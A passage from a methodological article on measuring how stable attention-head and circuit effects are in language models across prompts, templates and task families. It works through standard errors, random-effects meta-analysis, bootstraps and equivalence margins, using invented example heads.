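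Méloux and colleagues recognise that treating all connections as equal could hide a stable core, and one of their experiments suggests that there is one. They found 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small while varying the data, the intervention, the estimation method and other settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections ever appeared in a circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. The most frequent connection, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92 percent, and the connection from one head in layer 9 to the output appeared in 84 percent. A researcher studying that head would have found it in most versions of the analysis, even though the circuits around it kept changing.

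To find out how steady one head's effect is across templates, an experimenter should compute its average effect in each template and the standard deviation of those averages. To compare all heads, the experimenter can correlate the full rankings from two templates. This avoids a cut-off, so a head that moves from 10th place to 12th counts as having barely moved.

### Subtasks within arithmetic

Subtasks are another source of variation inside a family. The study of data-driven circuit discovery tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five versions of addition. Two used symbols ("10 + 50 =" and "10 + 30 + 20 =") and three used words, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?". The model got at least 96 percent right on every version, so differences in competence can't explain differences in the circuits.

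The experiment compared five pairs of versions of the addition task. In three pairs, the circuit found on each version also worked on the other. In the remaining two, only one of the circuits did. Addition was therefore among the steadier tasks, though the comparison covered only five pairs in a single model.

Where transfer went only one way, a natural explanation is that one version needs everything the other needs and something more. A further analysis in the same study fits this explanation. It automatically grouped a mixture of two-number and three-number sums by the connections that mattered for each problem, then found a circuit for each group. The circuit from the group dominated by three-number sums worked on both kinds, while the circuit from the two-number group worked only on its own kind. A head that matters only for tracking a running total would have an effect on "10 + 30 +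 20 =" and little or none on "10 + 50 =". Averaging over both would make it look as if the head had a moderate effect on addition.

These results cover only numbers below 1,000, because every operand and answer had to be a single token. A study that includes longer numbers has to run the baseline gate for each length, because a model that adds two-digit numbers well may fail on six-digit ones.

Another task in the same study shows that an average over such subtasks can hide large differences. The prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes and asked about one box, and the versions differed only in that box's position in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and last positions had an overlap of 0.41. The circuit for the first position recovered 93 percent of the model's preference for the right answer at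 that position, but 27 percent at the last. The change was gradual, so comparing two neighbouring positions would have suggested a stable mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues measure structural stability as the average Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. The same measure can compare subtasks if the experimenter finds one circuit for each number of digits and computes the overlap for every pair. The average doesn't show how overlap changes with length, but the full grid of pairs shows whether overlap falls steadily as the numbers get longer or drops suddenly at one length, for example where the tokenizer starts to split them.

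For a single head, the experimenter can report a row of effects, one for each number of digits, with the intact model's score beside each. The number of digits should be treated differently from the template. Many other sentences would have worked as well as the chosen templates, so differences between templates are a source of error. One, two and three digits are themselves the cases of interest. If the effect grows from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5 as the number of digits increases, that trend is a finding about the head, and including it in a margin of error would hide it.

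### The standard error when prompts share a template

Suppose an experimenter measures a head's effect on $m$ prompts in each of $T$ templates. The effect on prompt $j$ of template $t$ has three parts:

$$d_{tj} = \mu + a_t + e_{tj}.$$

Here $\mu$, the quantity of interest, is the average effect over all the wordings the experimenter might have used. The term $a_t$ is the amount by which template $t$ shifts the effect for every prompt written in it, and $e_{tj}$ is the remaining deviation specific to prompt $j$ in that template. The standard deviation of $a_t$ across templates is $\sigma_T$, and that of $e_{tj}$ across prompts is $\sigma_P$.

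The average of all $T \times m$ effects differs from $\mu$ by the average of the template terms plus the average of the prompt terms. There are only $T$ template terms, however many prompts there are, so their average has variance $\sigma_T^2/T$. There are $Tm$ prompt terms, so theirs has variance $\sigma_P^2/(Tm)$. If the terms are independent, the variances add:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Tm}.$$

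Suppose a family has 5 templates with 200 prompts each, a template standard deviation of 0.2 nats and a prompt standard deviation of 0.5 nats. These values are invented because they can't be read from circuit overlaps. The template term is 0.04/5 = 0.008 and the prompt term is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, so the variance is 0.00825 and the standard error is 0.091 nats.

Pooling the 1,000 effects without regard to template gives a standard deviation of about 0.54 (the square root of 0.04 + 0.25). Dividing by the square root of 1,000 then gives a standard error of 0.017, less than a fifth of the correct value. The 1,000 prompts estimate the mean effect about as precisely as 35 independent ones would, because 0.29/0.00825 is about 35.

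The formula also shows why agreement between seeds can mislead. If each seed draws 1,000 new prompts from the same 5 templates, the averages will differ from seed to seed by only about 0.5/√1,000, or 0.016. Yet all of them may be wrong by 0.09 in the same direction, because they share those templates. Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of seeds understates the error even more, giving a standard error below 0.004 for twenty seeds.

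The table shows how the standard error changes with the design, under the same assumptions.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.067 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 10,000 in the same 5 templates barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 20 templates cuts the error roughly in half with no extra compute. Even 100 prompts over 20 templates give a better estimate than 10,000 over 5.

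Adding templates helps more than adding prompts when the template term dominates, which happens once $m$ exceeds $\sigma_P^2/\sigma_T^2$. In the example that ratio is 6.25, so adding prompts beyond about 6 per template brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the template standard deviation were only 0.02, the ratio would be 625, and adding prompts would still be worthwhile at 200 per template. A pilot run with a few templates gives a rough idea of which case applies.

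The experimenter can calculate the standard error without estimating the two standard deviations separately, by averaging the effects within each template, taking the standard deviation of those averages, and dividing by the square root of the number of templates. In the example, the five template averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.203, and 0.203/√5 is again 0.091. With so few templates, the 95 percent interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 (from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96. For a head with an average effect of 0.50, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.75, whereas the pooled calculation would have given 0.47 to 0.53.

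Resampling whole templates gives a similar answer when there are many templates. With 5, the bootstrap understates the standard error by about 11 percent on average, because it divides by 5 instead of 4 when estimating the variance, so the resulting intervals are too narrow.

The formula needs one more term for the design proposed earlier, in which each of 50 items appears in all 8 templates. An item such as the capital of Japan may have an unusually large effect in every wording, so its 8 prompts aren't independent of each other. If $I$ is the number of items, $\sigma_I$ the standard deviation of these item effects and $\sigma_R$ that of what remains, the variance becomes

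$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TI}.$$

Suppose the prompt standard deviation of 0.5 splits into 0.3 for items and 0.4 for the rest (the variances add, 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25). With 8 templates and 50 items, the terms for templates, items and the rest are 0.005, 0.0018 and 0.0004, which give a standard error of 0.085. The template term is still the largest, but adding items now reduces the standard error more than it does under the simpler formula.

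Half of those 8 templates are open completions and half are multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between formats may be much larger than the gap between two open completions. Pooling the formats to estimate template variance would inflate $\sigma_T$ and hide a systematic difference, so the experimenter should estimate the effect separately in each format. With 4 templates per format, each estimate will be rough. If only one improvement to the design is affordable, it should be more templates in each format.

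## Summarising the variation across families: a worked example

Given an effect and a standard error for each family, an experimenter can calculate how much the effect varies between families and how much of that variation is measurement error. The three heads below are invented. Their effects are in nats, and a positive effect means the model does worse without the head.

| Head | Facts | Arithmetic | Dates and times | Commonsense |
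|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Every effect has a standard error of 0.10, which comes mainly from the spread of the head's effect across templates.

### Mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation

Let $y_f$ be the measured effect on family $f$ and $k$ the number of families, here four. The mean, the standard deviation (SD) and the coefficient of variation (CV) are

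$$\bar y = \frac{1}{k}\sum_f y_f, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_f (y_f-\bar y)^2}{k-1}}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{s}{|\bar y|}.$$

For head B, the four effects add up to 1.60, so the mean is 0.40. The deviations from the mean are 0.20, 0.10, 0 and −0.30, and their squares add up to 0.14. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives an SD of 0.22, which is 0.54 times the mean.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
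| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sum of squared deviations | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| SD | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| CV | 0.10 | 0.54 | 8.4 |

A paper that reported only average effects would describe A and B identically. The CV distinguishes them, and because it has no units, it can also be used to compare heads with different average effects.

The CV is nearly useless for head C. C's effects are about twice as spread out as B's, but its CV is 16 times as large because the positive and negative effects cancel, leaving a mean close to zero. Changing the commonsense effect by one standard error, from −0.20 to −0.30, would raise the CV from 8.4 to 17.7, while changing it to −0.10 would lower the CV to 5.4.

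The same thing happens in other fields. *Reproducibility of adenosine stress cardiovascular magnetic resonance* counted the segments of heart muscle with poor blood supply in repeated heart scans. In the control group, the count was close to zero, as expected, and the two scans agreed perfectly in 96 percent of cases, yet the CV was 76 percent. An experimenter should therefore report the CV only when the mean is several standard errors from zero, and always print the SD beside it.

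A small CV can also be partly luck. If a head's true effect were exactly 0.40 in all four families, standard errors of 0.10 would still give the measured effects an SD of about 0.09 on average, and a CV of about 0.23. Head A's CV is only 0.10, so its four measurements happen to be closer together than we would expect from their standard errors.

### Separating real differences from measurement error

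Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine several trials of one drug, and the method they use is called meta-analysis. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the drug's true effect differs from trial to trial. With task families in place of trials, the model is

$$y_f = \theta_f + \varepsilon_f, \qquad \theta_f \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \varepsilon_f \sim N(0, \sigma_f^2).$$

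Here $\theta_f$ is the head's true effect on family $f$, and $\varepsilon_f$ is the measurement error, whose standard deviation is the standard error $\sigma_f$. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A claim that the effects are similar across families is a claim about $\tau$, the between-family SD.

The calculation starts with Cochran's $Q$, a weighted sum of squared deviations in which precise measurements count for more:

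$$Q = \sum_f w_f (y_f - \hat\mu)^2, \qquad w_f = \frac{1}{\sigma_f^2}, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{\sum_f w_f y_f}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

With equal standard errors, $\hat\mu$ is the ordinary mean and every weight is 1/0.01 = 100. For head B, $Q$ is 100 × 0.14 = 14. If the true effects were all the same, $Q$ would average $k-1$, or 3, and would reach 14 in about 0.3 percent of experiments.

The excess of $Q$ over 3 gives an estimate of the variance between families, which statisticians call the DerSimonian–Laird estimate:

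$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum_f w_f - \sum_f w_f^2 / \sum_f w_f}\right).$$

For B this is 11/300 = 0.037, and its square root is 0.19. With equal standard errors, the formula amounts to subtracting the error variance, 0.010, from the observed variance, 0.047, which leaves 0.037 for the true variance.

The statistic $I^2$ expresses the same excess as a share of $Q$:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right).$$

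B's value is 11/14, so about 79 percent of the variance in the measured effects comes from real differences between families.

With so few families, $\hat\tau$ should be reported with an interval. When the standard errors are equal, the sum of squared deviations divided by $\sigma^2+\tau^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so it lies between 0.216 and 9.35 with 95 percent probability. For B, the lower limit for $\tau^2$ is 0.14/9.35 − 0.01 = 0.005 and the upper limit is 0.14/0.216 − 0.01 = 0.64. Taking square roots gives a 95 percent interval for $\tau$ of 0.07 to 0.80.

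| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 0.5 | 14 | 53 |
| Chance of a $Q$ this large if all families were the same | 92% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |
| $I^2$ | 0% | 79% | 94% |
| Between-family SD, $\hat\tau$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 95 percent interval for $\tau$ | 0 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.80 | 0.22 to 1.56 |

Higgins and López-López (2025) explain in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that $I^2$ measures how much effects differ relative to measurement error, so it rises as the measurements become more precise. Researchers often misread it as the amount by which effects differ. Suppose the experimenter adds enough templates to cut head A's standard errors from 0.10 to 0.02, and the four effects don't change. Then $Q$ is 12.5 and $I^2$ is 76 percent, almost the same as B's, although A's between-family SD is only about 0.04.

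Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of surveys measuring how common a disease is. The median $I^2$ was 96.9 percent, because the surveys were so large that even trivial differences stood out from the error. The same could easily happen in ablation experiments, since extra templates are easy to add. They recommend presenting $\tau$ to describe how much the effects differ, and for heads it has the further advantage of being in nats.

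When standard errors are unequal, the value of $I^2$ also depends on the estimator. Higgins and López-López applied several published estimators to 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values between 47 and 94 percent. A paper should therefore name its estimator.

### The mean and the next family

The standard error of the mean has to include both the measurement error and the differences between families. With equal standard errors it is

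$$\text{SE}(\hat\mu) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\hat\tau^2}{k}}.$$

For head B, the standard error of the mean is √(0.0467/4) = 0.108. The t distribution with $k-1$ = 3 degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 3.18, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.74. B's average effect is clearly positive.

An experimenter who ignored the differences between families would calculate a standard error of 0.05 and an interval of 0.30 to 0.50. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* found that this mistake is common in medicine. Of 31 reviews that treated the effect as the same in every trial, 26 had potentially moderate or large differences between trials.

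The confidence interval describes the average effect across many families like these four, not the effect on any one of them. Measuring more families makes it narrower, however much they differ. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009), Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter show this with two sets of trials that have the same mean and standard error. One contains eight real trials whose results agree, and the other contains 80 invented trials whose results vary widely in size and direction.

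They proposed adding a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

For B the square root is √(0.0367 + 0.0117) = 0.220. The multiplier for 2 degrees of freedom is 4.30, so the interval runs from −0.55 to 1.35.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the mean | 0.24 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.74 | −0.62 to 0.72 |
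| 95 percent prediction interval for a new family | 0.18 to 0.62 | −0.55 to 1.35 | −1.93 to 2.03 |

B's prediction interval is wide because the head's effect varies between families and because four families give imprecise estimates of the mean and between-family SD. Suppose the experimenter knew that B's true mean was 0.40 and its true between-family SD was 0.19. Then 95 percent of families would have effects within 1.96 × 0.19 of the mean, between 0.02 and 0.78. A family at the low end would show almost no effect, and further measurement would not change that. The rest of the interval's width, down to −0.55 and up to 1.35, comes from the imprecise estimates. The table shows that more families would remove this extra width if B's mean and between-family SD stayed the same.

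| Families | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 to 0.74 | −0.55 to 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.25 to 0.55 | −0.07 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.30 to 0.50 | −0.01 to 0.81 |

Higgins and colleagues give a real example that resembles B. In 14 studies, people with eating disorders were on average slower than healthy controls at switching between tasks. The interval for the average difference was 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, which is above zero, but the prediction interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74, which includes zero.

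The justification for using $k-2$ degrees of freedom in the multiplier is weak. Higgins and colleagues call it a compromise, and *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* finds no convincing theoretical basis for it. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, uses $k-1$ instead, which would give B an interval of −0.30 to 1.10.

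Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, draw thousands of values of $\tau$ compatible with the observed $Q$ instead of relying on a single estimate. For each value, they draw a mean and then an effect for a new study, and the middle 95 percent of those effects is the interval. For head B this gives roughly −0.35 to 1.15. All three intervals include zero, so the choice of method doesn't change what we can conclude about a fifth family from B's four.

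In Noma and Schwarzer's simulations with few studies, the usual prediction intervals contained the new effect well under the intended 95 percent of the time, especially with five studies and small or moderate differences between them. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only with about five or more studies, because with fewer they can be spuriously wide or narrow. The four families here fall just short of that, which is a good reason to add a fifth. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* notes that a prediction interval does not show how uncertain $\tau$ is, and recommends giving the interval for $\tau$ as well.

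All of this assumes that the new family resembles the old ones. The formal condition is exchangeability, which Higgins and colleagues explain as having no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a larger effect in one family than in another. They stress that this is a judgement and doesn't require the studies to be randomly sampled, which helps here because nobody samples task families at random. But the condition fails if the experimenter expects a supposed knowledge head to matter for facts and not for sums. In that case the arithmetic effect tests a prediction, and it should be reported separately and left out of the general estimate of spread.

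### Effects that change sign

Neither the mean nor $\tau$ shows directly whether a head helps in some families and harms in others. Head C's effect is five standard errors above zero on facts and four below zero on arithmetic, but its mean is 0.05, with an interval that spans zero. A head with no effect in any family could have the same mean and interval.

Higgins and colleagues describe a test for this situation, which statisticians call qualitative interaction. The experimenter divides each effect by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for positive and negative effects. For C, the positive effects give 5² + 3² = 34 and the negative ones 4² + 2² = 20. The smaller sum is the test statistic, and with four families a value above 5.43 is significant at the 5 percent level. C is far above that threshold, while A and B score zero because they have no negative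 effects. The test usually has little power, so a result below the threshold is poor evidence that a head's effects all have the same sign.

### What an estimate of zero means

For head A, $Q$ is smaller than 3, so the formula would give a negative variance and the estimate is set to zero. A zero estimate does not prove that the head has the same effect in every family.

Suppose instead that a head's true effects have a between-family SD of 0.10, a quarter of A's mean. With standard errors of 0.10, the total variance is twice the error variance, and $Q$ behaves like twice a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom. In 32 percent of experiments, $Q$ would be below 3 and the estimated between-family SD would be zero. The usual test on $Q$, at the 0.05 level, would detect the differences only 27 percent of the time. Even if the true SD were 0.20, about as large as B's, the estimate would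 be zero in one experiment in ten.

Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013), in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, looked for the same problem in 57,397 medical meta-analyses. They simulated how often the estimated variation should be zero at different levels of true variation and compared this with how often it was zero. They concluded that undetected differences between trials were common, especially in small meta-analyses. They advise repeating the analysis with moderate and large values of $\tau$ to see whether the conclusion changes.

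For head A, the interval for $\tau$ extends up to 0.11. If $\tau$ were that large, the prediction interval would run from 0.13 to 0.67, using the normal multiplier of 1.96 because $\tau$ is now fixed by assumption. Even then, we could still claim that A would have a positive effect on a similar new family. We couldn't claim that its effects are identical across families, since an SD of 0.11 around a mean of 0.40 would be a noticeable difference.

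The table's confidence interval for A, 0.24 to 0.56, uses a standard error of 0.05, because four measurements with standard errors of 0.10 can't determine a mean more precisely than that. Dividing A's observed SD of 0.04 by √4, as a basic statistics course teaches, would give 0.02, which is too small. When the standard errors are equal, this is the same calculation as the widely used Hartung–Knapp method, which Deeks and colleagues warn gives intervals that are too narrow when the estimate of $\tau$ is zero.

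Smaller standard errors make it less likely that the estimated between-family SD is zero when the true SD is not. If the true SD is 0.10, halving the standard errors to 0.05 reduces the chance of a zero estimate from 32 to 10 percent. Halving them takes about four times as many templates per family when most of the error comes from differences between templates.

### A model of the raw effects

The calculation so far reduces each family to two numbers and treats the standard error as known. With the effect on every prompt available, the experimenter can fit one model to all of them. A mixed model, which combines a fixed average with several kinds of random variation, extends the earlier equation for a single family by one term:

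$$d_{ftj} = \mu + b_f + a_{ft} + e_{ftj}.$$

Here $d_{ftj}$ is the effect on prompt $j$ of template $t$ in family $f$, and $\mu$ is the average effect over families. The term $b_f$ is family $f$'s deviation from $\mu$ and has standard deviation $\tau$. The template term $a_{ft}$ and the prompt term $e_{ftj}$ have standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_P$, as before. The lme4 package in R fits the model with the formula `effect ~ 1 + (1 | family/template)`.

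If every family has $T$ templates with $m$ prompts each, the model gives nearly the same answer as the hand calculation. It estimates the between-family variance as the variance of the family averages minus the squared standard error of one family's average, which is $\sigma_T^2/T + \sigma_P^2/(Tm)$.

Estimating the template variation in all families together makes each family's interval about a quarter narrower. With 5 templates per family, it raises the degrees of freedom from 4 to 16, which lowers the multiplier for a 95 percent interval from 2.78 to 2.12. This assumes that effects vary equally across templates in every family, which would be wrong if, for example, the factual templates were all close variants of one sentence and the commonsense ones were not.

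The model also handles complications that the hand calculation can't. The baseline gate may remove some templates, leaving families with different numbers of them. The same 50 items may appear in every template, which requires an extra term for items. If the design includes both open completions and multiple-choice prompts, the model should include a fixed difference between the two formats. If every family uses the same frame, such as a four-option layout, the frame's effect is shared across families, and the formula above no longer fits because it treats each template as belonging to one family.

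But a mixed model still estimates $\tau$ from only four values of $b_f$, even with ten thousand more prompts from these families. If the claim concerns only these four families, the experimenter can report the four effects with their intervals and the differences between them, without modelling a distribution of families.

Software for mixed models also reports a "shrunken" effect for each family, pulled towards the overall mean. For head B, the weight on the overall mean is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\hat\tau^2)$ = 0.21, so the commonsense effect moves from 0.10 to 0.16. For head A, $\hat\tau$ = 0, so the weight is 1 and all four effects become 0.40. Papers should print the measured effects, because a table of shrunken effects would make A look uniform even though its measured effects differ.

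### Resampling templates before prompts

The bootstrap doesn't require the effects to follow a normal distribution. For a family with $T$ templates of $m$ prompts each, the experimenter resamples in two stages. In each round, they draw $T$ templates with replacement, then draw $m$ prompts with replacement from each drawn template, and average the effects. After 10,000 rounds, the range spanned by the middle 95 percent of the averages is the 95 percent confidence interval.

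*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to copy names during training, uses this procedure with 10,000 rounds. Its experiments had only three or four template groups each, so it also reports intervals computed by resampling items but not templates, and treats neither set of intervals as the sole measure of uncertainty. *SameFact* (2026), a benchmark of responses to safety information, was better suited to the procedure because it had 43 template families to resample.

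*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) shows how much the unit of resampling can matter in a comparison of language models on research ideas. It used 1,200 paired comparisons in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group shared the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the confidence intervals 11 to 27 percent wider but didn't change the ranking of the models.

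The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that draws templates and keeps all the prompts in each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two-stage version is more conservative. The template averages already include variation from their prompts, and the second stage adds that variation again. The table compares both bootstraps with the correct standard error, using the earlier SDs of 0.2 nats for templates and 0.5 nats for prompts.

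| Design | Correct | Cluster bootstrap | Two-stage bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 templates × 200 prompts | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| 20 templates × 5 prompts | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The two versions give nearly the same error estimate when each template has many prompts, and both understate the error when there are only 5 templates. With few prompts per template, the two-stage version overstates the error by about 18 percent, which is usually safer than understating it.

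Adding a third stage that resamples the families is a bad idea when there are only four. For head B, resampling the four effects gives a 95 percent interval for the mean of 0.20 to 0.55, about half as wide as the t-distribution interval of 0.06 to 0.74. Every resample draws from the same four numbers, so the bootstrap cannot represent a fifth family whose effect differs from all of them.

### Choosing a method and drawing the result

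The random-effects calculation needs only one effect and one standard error per family, so it takes a few minutes and works on published results even when per-prompt effects are unavailable. The mixed model is worth the extra work when the design is unbalanced, items repeat across templates, or there are too few templates per family to estimate each standard error separately. The two-stage bootstrap is better for the interval within one family when a few prompts have very large effects, provided the family has around 20 templates.

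The most useful plot is the forest plot, which is standard in medical reviews. Each family has its own row, with a square at the measured effect and a horizontal line for its 95 percent interval. A diamond at the bottom marks the mean and its confidence interval. The experimenter can add a bar beneath the diamond for the prediction interval, small dots for the individual templates, and a shaded band in each row for the effects of matched control heads. Plotting all the heads on one axis makes them easy to compare. Heads A and B would have diamonds centred on the same point, but B's interval for commonsense, from −0.10 to 0.30, would not overlap its interval for facts, from 0.40 to 0.80.

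## How much dispersion defeats the claim

Interpretability research appears to have no accepted limit on how much a component's effect may vary across tasks before a claim of generality fails. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for community guidelines and says that some judgements, such as whether an intervention steers a model well, may depend on arbitrary thresholds that suit only one case. Individual studies set their own cut-offs. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) used −5 percent on its own measure to decide which heads to remove. To address the concern that this figure was arbitrary, the study also tried values from −20 percent to 0. In the setting tested, the chosen heads stood out from random heads throughout that range.

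### The nearest thing to a threshold

Méloux and colleagues come closest to proposing a standard. They would call a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. Below that, they want researchers to add caveats about the circuit's reliability. They describe the figure as tentative and say a principled threshold needs wider discussion. The 0.8 threshold is also demanding, since their own bootstrap average over all models and tasks was 0.561.

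The proposal covers circuits within one task. Every resample draws from the same prompts, so a circuit could score a perfect 1 and still be useless on a second task. The index also ignores effect size, which matters most when studying a single head.

Even for circuits, how strict a threshold of 0.8 is depends on the experiment. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compared sets of whole components instead of connections. Over three resamples, their average index was between 0.80 and 0.92 for six models on the names and years tasks, so all twelve results would pass. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain half of all connections have an index of about one third, compared with 0.03 if each contains 5 percent. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that in vision models, overlap rose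 steadily as more examples were used to find each circuit, so whether a circuit passes a fixed threshold depends partly on the size of the dataset.

Two circuits with a low index may still work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, using words from frequency bands that ranged from rare to common. Two circuits found with words from the same band had an average index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model, so every model would miss the 0.8 mark. Yet in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch for one model and one task, where the circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size but their behaviour was almost uncorrelated.

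The toolkit also includes an optional index, the harmonic mean of three parts. One part is 1 minus the coefficient of variation (CV), with negative values set to zero, so a CV of 1 or more makes the whole index zero. The CV measures how much the effect of editing a model varies when researchers find the circuit again, not how much it varies across tasks. To compare tasks, Seth and colleagues divide a circuit's performance on a second task by its performance on the first. Neither the index nor this ratio has a pass mark.

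### Leaving unstable cases undecided

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, handle instability by abstaining on some components. They delete each of the examples that define a task with a fixed probability and run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest. They do this 1,000 times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits, and as outside the circuit if it is missing from nearly all of them. They abstain on the remaining components.

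The certificate guarantees, with 99.9 percent confidence, that a limited number of changes to the examples can't overturn a decision. In the image experiments, the deletion probability was 0.6 and the required share was 95 percent. Suppose that someone swaps one example for another. In 60 percent of the subsamples, the random deletion removes that example anyway, so the swap makes no difference. It can therefore change a component's share of appearances by at most 40 points, and a component above 95 percent stays above 55, which is still a majority. With two swaps, both examples disappear only 36 percent of the time. The share could then fall by 64 points, and the guarantee no longer holds. For a deletion probability $p$ and a required share $\tau_c$, the guarantee covers $r$ changes as long as

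$$p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau_c.$$

A guarantee that covers more changes requires deleting more examples. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, which means deleting nearly 99 percent of the examples in each subsample. The method therefore needs a large dataset.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits kept full accuracy on the names task with 12.9 percent of the model's connections, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary method. On the years task they needed 1 percent instead of 4. The image experiments suggest that abstention leaves out neurons that respond to things often pictured with an object. For the category "digital watch", many of the undecided neurons responded to hands and wrists.

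This guarantee can't cover a new task family, because turning 200 factual prompts into 200 sums takes 200 changes and defines another task. But the option to abstain is just as useful for a head tested on four families, where a claim can hold, fail or remain undecided. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses a similar sorting for connections. It varies the settings of the analysis instead of the prompts, and labels each connection as core, contingent or noise according to how often it appears. For a single head, an experimenter can repeat the test with zero and mean ablation and treat a verdict as settled only if the two agree.

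### When a head matters everywhere, in the same direction

The amount of variation that defeats a claim depends on the claim. The control band is the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the effects of matched control heads. A head matters in a family if the 95 percent interval for its effect lies wholly outside this band. If the interval lies wholly inside, the head does no more than an arbitrary head, and one such family refutes the claim that the head matters in every family. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the family is undecided.

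Head B from the worked example has an effect of 0.10 on commonsense, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30. If the control band for commonsense runs from −0.06 to 0.14, B's interval extends beyond both edges, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claim. To fit the interval inside the band, the experimenter would have to cut the standard error from 0.10 to 0.02, which takes about 25 times as many templates even if the estimate stays at 0.10. Showing that a head does nothing unusual can take many more templates than showing that it matters, and a paper that reports a non-significant effect as "no effect" has usually not tested enough templates to support that conclusion.

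The claim that a head's effect has the same direction everywhere holds if every interval lies on the same side of zero. It fails if one family shows a reversal too large to be noise. If a head had no effect in any of the four families, each family would have a 2.5 percent chance of producing an interval wholly below zero, and the chance of at least one such interval would be about 10 percent. Widening the intervals from 1.96 to 2.24 standard errors on each side lowers that chance to about 5 percent. Head C's effect on arithmetic, −0.40, is four standard errors below zero and counts as a reversal at either width. Its commonsense effect, −0.20, is two standard errors below zero and counts as a reversal only at 1.96.

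### Setting a margin for similar size

An ordinary significance test assumes that two effects are equal and looks for evidence against this. A small, noisy experiment will rarely find any, so a non-significant difference is poor evidence that the effects are similar. In equivalence testing, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as similar, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The claim of similarity is accepted only if the data rule this out. The whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference has to lie within the margin, which limits the risk of a false claim to 5 percent. Drug regulators use this test for generic medicines, typically requiring the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the amounts absorbed to lie between 80 and 125 percent.

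Suppose the experimenter sets a margin of 0.20 nats, half of head A's average effect. A's effects on facts and arithmetic differ by only 0.05. The standard error of that difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14, so the 90 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.28, which extends past the margin. Even if the two measurements were identical, the interval would run from −0.23 to 0.23, so no pair of families in this experiment could pass. Makou and colleagues report a similar limit for their tests of whether a circuit works better on the frequency band it came from. An advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so their negative result does not rule out smaller advantages.

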